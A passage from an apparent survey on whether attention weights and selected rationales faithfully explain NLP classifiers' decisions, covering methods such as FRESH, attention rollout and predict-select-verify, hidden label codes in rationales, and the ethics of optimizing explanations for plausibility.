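Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suspect that the trouble starts with what the classifier has to learn. Its only target is the label of the whole text, so it can discard information about individual words, and the link between $h_t$ and word $t$ weakens. They tried three ways to strengthen it. One joins the word's original vector $e_t$ to $h_t$. Another hides some words and trains the network to predict them from the vectors at their positions. The third, which they call tying, adds a penalty for the distance between the two vectors:

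$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2.$$

The constant $\delta$ controls a trade-off between using context and keeping $h_t$ close to $e_t$. At zero, the network is an ordinary LSTM. At a very high value, $h_t$ would have to equal $e_t$, so the encoder could not use context. According to Bibal and colleagues, keeping the vectors closer to their words led to more faithful explanations.

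Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, leave the encoder alone and change the average. They multiply each term by a number $s(x_t)$ that depends only on the word and the task, not on the context:

$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\, s(x_t)\, h_t.$$

In the simplest version, Lin-TaSc, the network learns one parameter $u$ for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's original vector by $u$, and adds up the entries of the result to get $s(x_t)$. "Waste" therefore has the same $s$ in every review. There are two more elaborate versions. One weights each entry of the word's vector separately, and the other passes the vector through a small convolutional network.

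Chrysostomou and Aletras tested five datasets, five encoders (including BERT) and two kinds of attention. They deleted words from the text itself, which is closer to what a heatmap seems to promise than deleting vectors after the encoder. They counted how often deleting the top-ranked word flipped the decision, and what share of the words they had to delete before it flipped. These are the average results for additive attention:

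| Ranking of the words | Flips from deleting one word: ordinary, Lin-TaSc | Share deleted before a flip: ordinary, Lin-TaSc |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4%, 7.3% | 44%, 39% |
| Attention weight times its gradient | 11.7%, 14.0% | 32%, 17% |

The plain weights, which heatmaps normally show, improved little. Flipping a decision took somewhat fewer deletions, but the weights became worse at finding the single most important word. Most of the improvement came from multiplying each weight by its gradient.

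In a model with two classes, the plain attention weight already left out the vector's score $z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$, and now it also leaves out $s(x_t)$. Multiplying the weight by the gradient restores both.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared their best ranking with word deletion, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Theirs needed fewer deletions to change the model's decision in 40 of 50 comparisons. However, they applied the other methods to models without the scaling, so both the models and the explanations differed. They report that the scaling usually improved the other methods too. Part of the gain may therefore come from scaling making the model's decisions depend on fewer words or flip more easily, which would help any reasonable ranking.

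Bibal and colleagues describe other attempts to make attention explain models better. Moradi and colleagues, working on translation, added a penalty for unfaithful attention to the training loss. They measured faithfulness by removing the largest weight, equalizing the weights and shuffling them, and reported both better faithfulness scores and better translations. The faithfulness scores are less convincing, though, because the model was trained to do well on that measure. Meister and colleagues examined the common belief that attention is easier to interpret when it is sparse, with most weights at or near zero. They found that enforcing sparsity generally made attention agree less with other measures of importance. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) aims instead for plausibility, as its title indicates, and compares heatmaps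 with ground-truth highlights.

All these repairs require a new model. They can help a hospital that is about to train a classifier, but they don't explain the decisions of one already in use.

### Many heads and layers

In each layer of a transformer, every attention head computes for each position a separate weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The next layer repeats this on the results. There is therefore no single row of weights to display, and in the later layers the vector at each position already combines information from multiple words.

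Even within one head, the weights may not be the only ones that produce its output. Let $A$ be the head's matrix of weights, with one row per position, and let $T$ now stand for the matrix of vectors that the head averages. The output is $AT$. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that different weights can give an identical output when a text has more tokens than the head's vectors have dimensions. If a row of numbers $v$ satisfies $vT = 0$, adding it to a row of $A$ changes nothing. With $d_s$ tokens and vectors of $d_v$ dimensions, the number of independent rows of this kind is

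$$d_s - \text{rank}(T) \geq d_s - d_v.$$

Attention weights must also sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) accounts for this and gives $d_s > d_v + 1$ as a sufficient condition for different weights to produce the same output. For a text of 200 tokens ($d_s$) and vectors of 64 dimensions ($d_v$), there are at least 135 independent ways to change each row without changing the output. The softmax makes every weight positive, and a small enough change keeps it positive.

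Suppose a head averages three one-number vectors: 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder "effective attention". In BERT, much of the attention to the marker that separates sentences turned out to have no effect on the output. Bibal and colleagues regard effective attention as one of the more promising ways to produce faithful explanations.

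*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* objects that the subtraction ignores the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. In the small example, the effective attention for 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 is about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which adds up to only 0.86. A corrected subtraction that preserves the sum gives one third to each token. The second token therefore has the largest original weight, the third has the largest effective attention, and all three are equal after the correction. All three sets of weights give the same output, so the weights displayed depend on a mathematical convention as well as on the model.

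*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition that counts alternative weights only if the head could have computed them itself. This is the transformer version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that an experimenter can't set the weights at will.

Other researchers combined the weights with other parts of the network. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Goro Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of each token's vector after the attention head multiplies it by its weight. If one token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, the result has length 0.08. A second token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 gives a result of length 0.4, five times as long, but a heatmap of the weights would highlight the first token more. Like a weight, though, a length is never negative, so it can't show whether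 a word counts for or against a prediction.

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema's *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) deals with the layers. Their method of attention rollout, as Kitada (2023), in *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, describes it, multiplies the attention matrices together. Take a text of two words and a network of two layers. In the upper layer, the position that makes the prediction gives a weight of 0.2 to position 1 and 0.8 to position 2. In the lower layer, position 1 takes 0.9 of its content from word 1 and 0.1 from word 2, while position 2 takes 0.6 from word 1 and 0.4 from word 2. The rollout score of word 1 is

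$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66,$$

and word 2 gets the remaining 0.34. A heatmap of the upper layer alone would have highlighted word 2.

Attention flow, their other method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow between each word and the output. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the same example, word 1 can send 0.2 through position 1 and 0.6 through position 2, for a total of 0.8. Word 2 can send 0.1 and 0.4, for a total of 0.5.

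Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky proved that attention flows are Shapley values and that ordinary attention weights are not. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a payoff fairly among players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds, over all the orders in which the players could join. In the toy model where either "waste" or "awful" is enough, whichever word joins first adds everything, so each gets half the credit, as with integrated gradients.

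This gives flow a mathematical justification that raw attention lacks, but the payoff it divides is the flow through the attention graph, not the probability the model gives to a class. Flow and rollout use only the attention weights. They correct for mixing between layers but don't account for what the averaged vectors contain or how the final layer uses them.

### Testing attention by intervention

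Outside NLP, some recent work tests attention before offering it as an explanation. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, built a model that forecasts measurements taken at irregular times, such as a patient's heart rate and lactate levels. The model applies attention to vectors that each belong to a single variable, which avoids the mixing of inputs that causes trouble in a BiLSTM. They say they verified that the model's explanations are faithful, using tests that erase attention.

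Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, studied a fake-speech detector that uses attention to weight the outputs of 13 layers of a large speech encoder. The queries come from hand-designed acoustic features, such as irregularities in the voice. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention step and recorded how much the equal error rate rose, which is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. If attention is faithful, removing the layers with the most weight should raise this rate the most.

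For replayed recordings of real voices, the attention weights were largely faithful. The rank correlation between a layer's weight and the harm from removing it was 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is no evidence of faithfulness. Yet the attention map barely changed when Won recomputed it on random resamples of the data, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 between the resulting maps.

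Won then removed the entire branch that combines the acoustic features with the encoder through attention. The error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed speech but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech, so the branch had been increasing errors there. Won concludes that attention was faithful only where the system needed this branch. Vashishth and colleagues found a similar pattern across tasks.

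The evidence is thin, since it comes from 13 layers of a model that Won trained only once. A common correction for testing two conditions would require a p-value below 0.025, which the result for replayed speech narrowly misses. Using the error rate is also a problem, because faithfulness concerns what influenced the decisions, whether or not they were right. If the layers with the most attention were causing wrong answers about synthetic speech, removing them would lower the error rate, and the test would count attention as unfaithful even though those layers were influential. Measuring how much each removal changes the system's outputs would avoid this.

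## Rationales that the prediction is forced to depend on

The explanation methods discussed so far are meant to identify which words a classifier used after reading the whole text. An alternative is to limit which words the classifier receives. One network selects a few words, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. If the first network leaves out the word "theater", the second cannot have relied on that word, so there is no need to test for it.

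### Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's selector and predictor

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design that later rationale models build on. A selector reads the entire text and gives each word a probability of being selected. A random draw from these probabilities produces a list $z$ with a 1 for every selected word and a 0 for every other word. A predictor then receives only the selected words.

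Nobody tells the selector which words are good reasons. For a text $x$ with the correct rating $y$, training tries to minimize the expected value of

$$\text{cost}(z) = (\hat{y}(z) - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the predictor's error when it sees only the rationale. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so it penalizes fragmented rationales. In one of the paper's examples, a beer review gives five stars for look, and the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Those six words form one stretch in the middle of the review, so their penalty is $6\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$. Six scattered words would have a penalty of $6\lambda_1 + 12\lambda_2$. With $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$, as in the paper's main experiment, the penalties are $10\lambda_1$ for the single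 stretch and $30\lambda_1$ for the scattered words.

This cost is hard to minimize. A word is either in or out, so there is no gradient to show how a slightly different selection would change the error. Computing the expected cost exactly would mean adding up every possible selection, and a review of 145 words, the average in their data, has more than $10^{43}$. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few selections per text and estimate the gradient for the selector's parameters $\theta$ from

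$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

This makes selections with a high loss less probable, but the estimate is noisy because it uses only a few draws. The two networks also learn at the same time, so a good selection can have a high loss because the predictor has not yet learned to use it. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018), Bao and colleagues trained the same kind of model with the "Gumbel trick", a smooth approximation to the random draw, to make training faster and more stable.

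For ratings of appearance, 96% of the words selected by the better version came from sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% of the words given the most weight by an attention model. The figures were 95% and 88% for smell, and 80% and 65% for palate. The selected words were usually on the right topic, but this doesn't show that they justified the rating.

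Lei and colleagues also chose training reviews in which the ratings for different qualities were less correlated. A beer rated highly for one quality tends to be rated highly for the others, so a model could predict the rating for look from remarks about taste. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) deals with the same problem by adding altered texts that weaken such correlations. But if a predictor judges look by remarks about taste, a rationale that quotes those remarks is faithful, and the developer can use it to spot the fault.

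### FRESH

The paper that all four researchers from the 2019 dispute wrote together keeps the division between selecting and predicting, but trains the parts separately. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call their method FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding). It has three steps:

1. They train a transformer such as BERT on the full texts and use it only to score the words, either by gradients or by attention. The attention score of a word is the weight it gets from a marker at the start of the text, in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the heads.
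2. A rule turns the scores into a snippet. It keeps either the $k$ words with the highest scores or the unbroken span of $k$ words with the highest total.
3. They train a new classifier on the snippets and their labels. In training and in use, it gets only the snippet.

The scores in the first step need not be faithful to the model that produced them. If attention measures importance poorly, the snippets will be less useful and the new classifier less accurate, but the snippets will still be its only input. FRESH can therefore use attention without assuming that attention is explanation.

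The extractor can also be a network trained to imitate the rule, so developers can add rationales marked by people. Adding these improved results slightly for clinical trials but did not improve them for reading comprehension.

The table gives average F1 scores on the test sets, using the best version of each method.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Share kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
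|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of a sentence | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AG News | Topic of an article | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | Effect of a treatment in a clinical trial | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies | Sentiment of a film review | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer fits a passage | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

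On the film reviews and MultiRC, FRESH lost one point by discarding most of the text. On SST it lost nine, probably because a fifth of a 17-word sentence is just three or four words. The comparison with the older model slightly favours FRESH, since it uses the best of four versions of FRESH and the best of two versions of the older model. But FRESH was much more stable. Across five random seeds on SST, the older model's F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 when it kept separate words, while FRESH's F1 with attention scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.82. The older model also required a search for suitable penalties and tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues had to cut its rationales to a fixed length.

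Paid workers then did the same task as the predictor. Three of them saw each rationale without the rest of the text, guessed the label and rated the rationale's readability from 1 to 5. The rationales came from 100 texts in each of two datasets.

| Rationale | Movies: correct labels | Movies: readability | MultiRC: correct labels | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.8 | 87% | 4.2 |
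| FRESH, one span | 92% | 3.9 | 69% | 3.7 |
| FRESH, separate words | 87% | 3.6 | 65% | 2.5 |
| Lei and colleagues, one span | 88% | 4.2 | 57% | 3.6 |
| Random span | 84% | 3.8 | 65% | 3.5 |
| Random words | 65% | 2.1 | 58% | 2.4 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that their rationales are "reasonably plausible", but the results for random spans make this less impressive. People guessed the sentiment of a film review correctly 84% of the time from a random span, and on MultiRC the gap between FRESH and a random span was only four percentage points. The evidence for a preference for unbroken text is clearer.

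### What the design guarantees

No word outside the snippet reaches the predictor, however complex the predictor is. The predictor encodes the snippet from scratch, so a word such as "waste" can influence it only if the snippet contains that word. On MultiRC and Evidence Inference, however, the predictor also reads the whole question, which is not part of the rationale.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't readily say why the extractor selected a particular snippet, or how the predictor used it. A snippet from a film review has about 200 words, many of which may not have affected the prediction. FRESH also explains only the new classifier, not the full-text model that scored the words.

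The guarantee covers only the second step, in which the predictor sees just the selected words. The selector reads the whole text, so an unselected word can still change the prediction by changing the selection. The claim that the prediction depended only on the selected words may therefore be false for the system as a whole.

### A label hidden in the choice of words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can go badly wrong. If the selector can tell by itself whether a beer review is positive, it could pass on only a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The predictor would learn this code and predict accurately. Each rationale would be sufficient for its prediction, but a reader would learn nothing about the beer from it.

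The training objective does not prevent this. A single punctuation mark in the middle of a review adds only $\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$ to the penalty, or $5\lambda_1$ in the setting above, half as much as the phrase about the ruby colour. So the penalties meant to make rationales readable can favour a code over a phrase that contains real evidence for the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such rationales "Trojan explanations". The selected words could also encode the decision through their position, their number, or how many capital letters they contain. To look for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess a system's decision from which positions were selected, without the words themselves. On IMDb, where random guessing would get 50%, it guessed 69% of the decisions correctly for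 the model by Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH. FRESH had the lower figure on four of the five datasets with results for both, which makes sense because nothing in its training encourages the extractor to signal the decision to the predictor.

Jacovi and Goldberg also tried to predict the older model's decisions from the rationale's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On IMDb, these features predicted 58% of the decisions, compared with 51% when the counts came from the full text. They concede that such results don't prove that the predictor uses these signals. The position of genuine evidence can also indicate the label, for instance if disappointed reviewers save their verdict for the end. And random guessing is a weak baseline if a system predicts one label more often than the other.

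A hidden decision is harder to notice when the rationale looks sensible. Their example is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector might have learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but been trained to imitate rationales written by people, who would avoid giving that word as a reason. It could classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which would then predict "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, but a reader could not tell this from the rationale.

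### What readers take a highlight to mean

By the usual standard, both the punctuation mark and "disappointed" are faithful rationales, because the predictor saw nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that this standard is incomplete, using a distinction from research on how people explain behaviour. Causal attribution identifies the steps that led to an action, and social attribution assigns a purpose to those steps, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People also assign purposes to what models do, so a highlight leads them to assume a purpose that the system may not have.

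A reader could reasonably assume that a highlight serves one of two purposes. It may be a summary, chosen before any decision and containing enough information to make one, or it may be evidence, chosen after a decision to support it. A selector trained on the task guarantees neither. It may already have determined the label when it chooses the highlight, in which case the highlight is not a neutral summary. The highlight is also not evidence for a decision made independently of it, because the official prediction comes afterwards and depends on it.

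Jacovi and Goldberg require "aligned" faithfulness, meaning that the explanation must describe the causal steps accurately and each step must behave as readers of the explanation expect. Aligned faithfulness differs from plausibility, which they consider unethical to pursue as a goal. If a model classifies reviews by their commas, highlighting the commas as evidence would match what readers expect of evidence, but it would not convince them that the model is good.

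To meet the requirement, they reverse the order in a method they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first reads the full text and gives a label. The selector then looks for a highlight, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same label when it is given only the highlighted words. The selector can't influence the decision because it runs after the label is chosen. Accuracy doesn't drop either, whereas they calculate that switching from full text to FRESH snippets increased the error on SST by 90%.

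Many highlights would pass the check, including a trivial one such as "nice" in a long and mixed review that the model calls positive. The method therefore lets the user ask why the model chose one label rather than another. The user marks words that seem to support the other label, and the system finds the smallest addition to those words that restores the model's actual choice. In one example, a model filed an article about faulty Siemens phones under science and technology instead of business. It chose business when given the article without its headline. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to bring back the error, so a developer knows where to look.

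Predict-select-verify keeps the selector from causing the decision, but it gives up the guarantee that motivated rationale models in the first place. A verified highlight shows that the selected words would have been enough for the same label, not that the model relied on them. In the film example, a full-text model could decide on "negative" because of "Iran", and "disappointed" alone could still pass the check. The reader would again see a respectable reason instead of the real one.

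### Controlling the words left out

Yu and colleagues keep the selector first and add a third network. It tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out, and the selector learns to make this difficult. If $L_p$ is the loss of the ordinary predictor and $L_c$ that of the third network, the selector's cost gains a term proportional to

$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\; 0).$$

The term falls to zero once the left-out words predict the label worse than the rationale does by at least the margin $h$. A rationale consisting of a lone comma now receives a large penalty, because the left-out words contain all the real evidence.

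They also tested a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses this prediction when choosing words. That should make a code especially easy to learn. The table gives the accuracy on short reviews of a beer's appearance, where a full-text classifier reached 87.1%.

| Selector | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
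| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same, with the third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that predicts first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with the third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The predictor was almost perfectly accurate when given rationales from the selector that predicts first. Yet the words this selector left out contained more evidence for the label than those left out by random selection, a strong sign that the rationales encoded the label. Adding the third network largely corrected this, but it made little difference to the original model. In every case, the words left out still predicted the label far better than chance.

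Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, point out that the selector can get around this remedy by passing on all the relevant words along with the code. The third network then finds nothing useful in the remainder, but the predictor may read only the code. The longer rationale also makes the problem harder to spot. They also describe a selector that predicts the label from the full text and then passes on the three most positive or three most negative words to match that label. Its rationales would look excellent, even though the selector, a network that nobody understands, had made the decision.

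They therefore argue that a rationale explains a prediction only if people understand how the selector chose it. To test current selectors against this standard, they replaced single words in SST sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and looked at cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The rationale changed in 23% of cases for a model of the kind Lei and colleagues built, and in 34% for a 2019 model by Bastings, Aziz and Titov. In the 2019 model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 pairs right, close to chance.

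Most of these changes involved a single word. An unstable selection does not necessarily contain a code, because two words may be equally good evidence and a small change may determine which one is selected. But the results count against calling such models interpretable by design.

Zheng and colleagues also disagree with Jacovi and Goldberg about the order of the steps. They want the selector to run first and collect evidence for every label without bias. They also object that a model may respond arbitrarily to a text with most of its words missing. Jacovi and Goldberg try to reduce that risk by also training the predictor on randomly highlighted texts.

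### Making the predictor ignore codes

A selector's code works only if the predictor learns it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that popular methods that train the selector and predictor together allow the selections to encode predictions. Their method REAL-X instead uses a predictor that estimates how the label actually depends on any given subset of the input. Such a predictor should not strongly favor either label when given only a comma, because commas occur in both kinds of review. A related method, EVAL-X, detects encoded predictions in existing explanations.

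*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training lacks this protection. The usual goal, which *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) also describes, is to find the rationale $Z$ that has the most mutual information with the label $Y$, meaning that it most reduces uncertainty about the label. But training estimates this from the snippets that the current selector $g$ supplies, so it measures $P(Y \mid Z, g)$ rather than $P(Y \mid Z)$. Suppose every review contains a full stop, so that its presence gives no information about the label. If the selector happens to pick full stops mainly from positive reviews, a full stop among its snippets becomes a sign of a positive review. The predictor learns this pattern, and its success reinforces the selector's choice.

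One experiment selected 10% of each beer review at random. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews managed only about 58% on the same snippets, which suggests that they contained little real evidence. The predictor trained on snippets did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorized accidental patterns. The random selection carried no code, but the experiment shows how readily a predictor learns meaningless patterns, and a code could develop from such patterns.

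Their remedy trains a second selector as an attacker, which searches each review for tokens that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, for example, the attacker can select one from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor towards giving each label a 50% probability when it sees only the attacker's selection.

The attacker might also find genuine evidence, such as a word of praise in a negative review. Liu and colleagues argue that this does limited harm. If praise were equally common in positive and negative reviews, the predictor would train on it with a target of 1 from the ordinary selector and 0.5 from the attacker, and would end up predicting 0.75. If praise is more common in positive reviews, the predicted probability is higher.

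The attacker succeeded very often against the original type of model without the remedy, but only about half the time with it. The overlap between rationales and human-marked words rose by 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, though each comparison used only one random seed. This overlap measures plausibility more than faithfulness. It can detect a selector that selects full stops, but the selector that Zheng and colleagues imagined, which makes a hidden prediction and selects three well-chosen words, would score well.

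## Whether a plausible explanation has value if it is not faithful

An explanation can convince people while hiding how a system reached its decision. For example, a selector may choose a label first and then pick plausible words to match it. The critics of attention treat this as a failure. Other researchers have built systems that give convincing explanations without trying to make them faithful, because people explain their own behaviour in much the same way.

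### Rationalization as a goal

Wiegreffe and Pinter cite a comparison with human rationalization from Riedl's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019). Listeners accept people's accounts of their own actions, though they know these aren't exact records of what went on in the brain. Riedl suggests that a machine could likewise give the explanation a person would give for the same behaviour.

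A literal account of a program's computation would often be useless to a layperson. Riedl gives the example of explaining that a program took an action because, in many trials of similar situations, that action had the best chance of maximizing future reward. The same explanation would apply to nearly every action the program takes.

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) describe a system that generates rationalizations for a program playing the arcade game Frogger. They write that rationalizations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process" but must still give some insight into what the program is doing.

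In a test of whether people like such explanations, 53 people watched videos of three robots making identical moves in a version of the game. One robot gave rationalizations, the second only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers. When participants ranked the robots by satisfaction, they most often put the rationalizing robot first. One participant said that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", while another complained that it talked too much. No robot gave faithful reasons in plain English, so the study can't show whether people would have liked those just as much.

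### The Frogger studies of 2019

For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected explanations from 60 people who played the game. The game paused after each move so that the player could say aloud why they had made it, which produced more than 2,000 moves with explanations. A network then learned to generate an explanation from a description of the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the remaining lives. One version received only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around the frog, and the other the whole board.

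In the first study, 128 people watched five videos, each showing one move with three explanations. The network had written one, the researchers had chosen another as the best human explanation, and the third was a random human explanation, usually of some other move. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each explanation

- made them confident in the character's ability
- looked as if a human had made it
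- adequately justified the move
- helped them understand why the character had behaved as it did

Explanations from both versions of the network did significantly better than the random explanations on all four questions, and the best human explanations did better still. Ehsan and colleagues concede that the random explanations, which often mentioned things unrelated to the scene, are a weak baseline.

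In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions directly. The whole-board version gave longer explanations with more planning. It inspired more confidence in 48 people, and the other version did in 15. People also preferred the whole-board version for a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or had done something unexpected (45 to 18).

These results show that the explanations were plausible, but the moves in the videos came from human players, so there was no machine decision for the explanations to report. The network's input also contained nothing about how the player had chosen the move. Some participants still treated the explanations as descriptions of the robot's thinking. One preferred the detailed version after a mistake because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". Riedl's comparison with human conversation depends on listeners knowing that the account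 is inexact, but this participant was ready to use it to repair a machine.

Riedl himself gives a reason to want more than plausibility. He thinks that after a failure, a layperson mainly wants a remedy and must first learn whether the cause was a faulty sensor, a wrong model, biased data or something else. A network trained on human players' remarks has no examples of a faulty sensor, so it would probably explain such a failure in terms of cars and logs.

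Wiegreffe and Pinter cite the 2019 work by Ehsan and colleagues as evidence that explanations written after the fact increase trust in a system. Participants reported confidence, but Ehsan and colleagues did not measure whether participants relied on the system more or did any task better.

### A physician's ratings of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that neither 2019 paper invalidates earlier work that aimed only at plausible explanations. One of their examples is *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach et al., 2018), which Wiegreffe co-wrote. Its classifier assigns standard codes for diagnoses and treatments to hospital discharge summaries. It computes separate attention weights for each code, so each code has its own heatmap.

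For each of 100 predicted codes, Mullenbach and colleagues had four methods each pick a four-word phrase from the summary. A physician saw each phrase with five words of context on either side, without knowing which method had picked it, and marked the snippets that adequately explained the presence of the code. The physician could also mark snippets as highly informative.

| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
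|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues conclude that attention finds meaningful explanations. This is less impressive because, with a single physician and 100 codes, attention's results are indistinguishable from those of the method in the second row, which doesn't use the classifier. That method searches the summary for the phrase that most resembles the code's description. Sometimes it fails badly. For "Systolic heart failure, unspecified", it chose a passage saying that the systolic pressure in an artery was normal. Mullenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it also had an advantage, because they left out the cases, about 12%, in which no phrase matched the description.

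The physician was judging why a code applied to the patient, not why the classifier predicted it. A text search can work well for finding why a code applies, but it cannot explain the classifier's prediction. Still, why the code applies may be what matters to a hospital employee who has to approve it, since the employee needs a supporting passage and can check it by reading it.

### The judge and the recidivism score

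Jacovi and Goldberg say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Suppose the prediction rests mainly on the defendant's age, but the explanation attributes it to earlier convictions. The judge then has no reason to ask whether age should count. The judge may also discount the prediction to avoid counting the convictions twice, even though they never influenced it.

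The plausible explanation does more harm than an absurd one or none at all, because it gives the judge no reason to ask questions. An absurd explanation would prompt them, and with no explanation the judge would at least know that the reasons for the score were unknown. Training in machine learning may not protect people from this, since Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too readily.

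In this example, the harm comes from the judge's belief that the explanation is faithful. A notice that the explanation does not describe how the model computed the score would correct that belief, but it would also leave the judge with little reason to read the explanation.

### Content words and punctuation

A plausible explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answer. Users still do better with them, because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others.

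Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. It highlights content words when its answer is right and punctuation when its answer is wrong. A user who knows nothing about the subject and accepts every answer gets 80 right. The user can instead reverse the 20 answers that come with highlighted punctuation and get all 100 right.

Jacovi and Goldberg use the example to warn that users' performance is no evidence of faithfulness. They add that any correlation between plausibility and correctness will improve performance, but this claim is slightly too strong. With a weak correlation, a user might accept 90% of 80 right answers and 80% of 20 wrong ones. The user then keeps 72 right answers and corrects 4 wrong ones, ending with 76 right instead of the 80 from accepting everything. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting answers helps only if the rejected ones are more often wrong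 than right.

The imagined system is useful because it somehow detects its own errors. A plain warning next to the doubtful answers would help the user just as much, without a false claim about which words mattered.

The example is also a poor argument for making explanations as plausible as possible. The highlights help only because they look implausible when the answer is wrong. If the developers changed the system so that it always highlighted content words, even wrong answers would come with sensible-looking explanations, and the user would be back to 80.

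### Is it ethical to aim for plausibility?

In their later paper on aligned faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. Drawing on research into how people explain things, they note that an explanation can help someone learn, test whether the explainer has understood, correct the explainer, assign blame, or persuade. A person who asks for an explanation of a model's decision wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct, even if it is. A system built to be convincing therefore has a different goal from its user. They say that when the model is wrong, the difference between these goals is like that between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie.

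This argument does not require the model to intend anything, because the developers choose what to optimize. Jacovi and Goldberg object to optimizing explanations to convince users, not to explanations that happen to be convincing. They want users to understand the steps a model took and then decide for themselves whether those steps are plausible.

They name three uses for highlights, and two clearly require faithfulness. Someone disputing a decision may argue that the model ignored an important passage, which is pointless if the highlights don't show what the model used. A developer debugging the model needs to know whether it relied on the wrong words or made a wrong prediction from the right ones.

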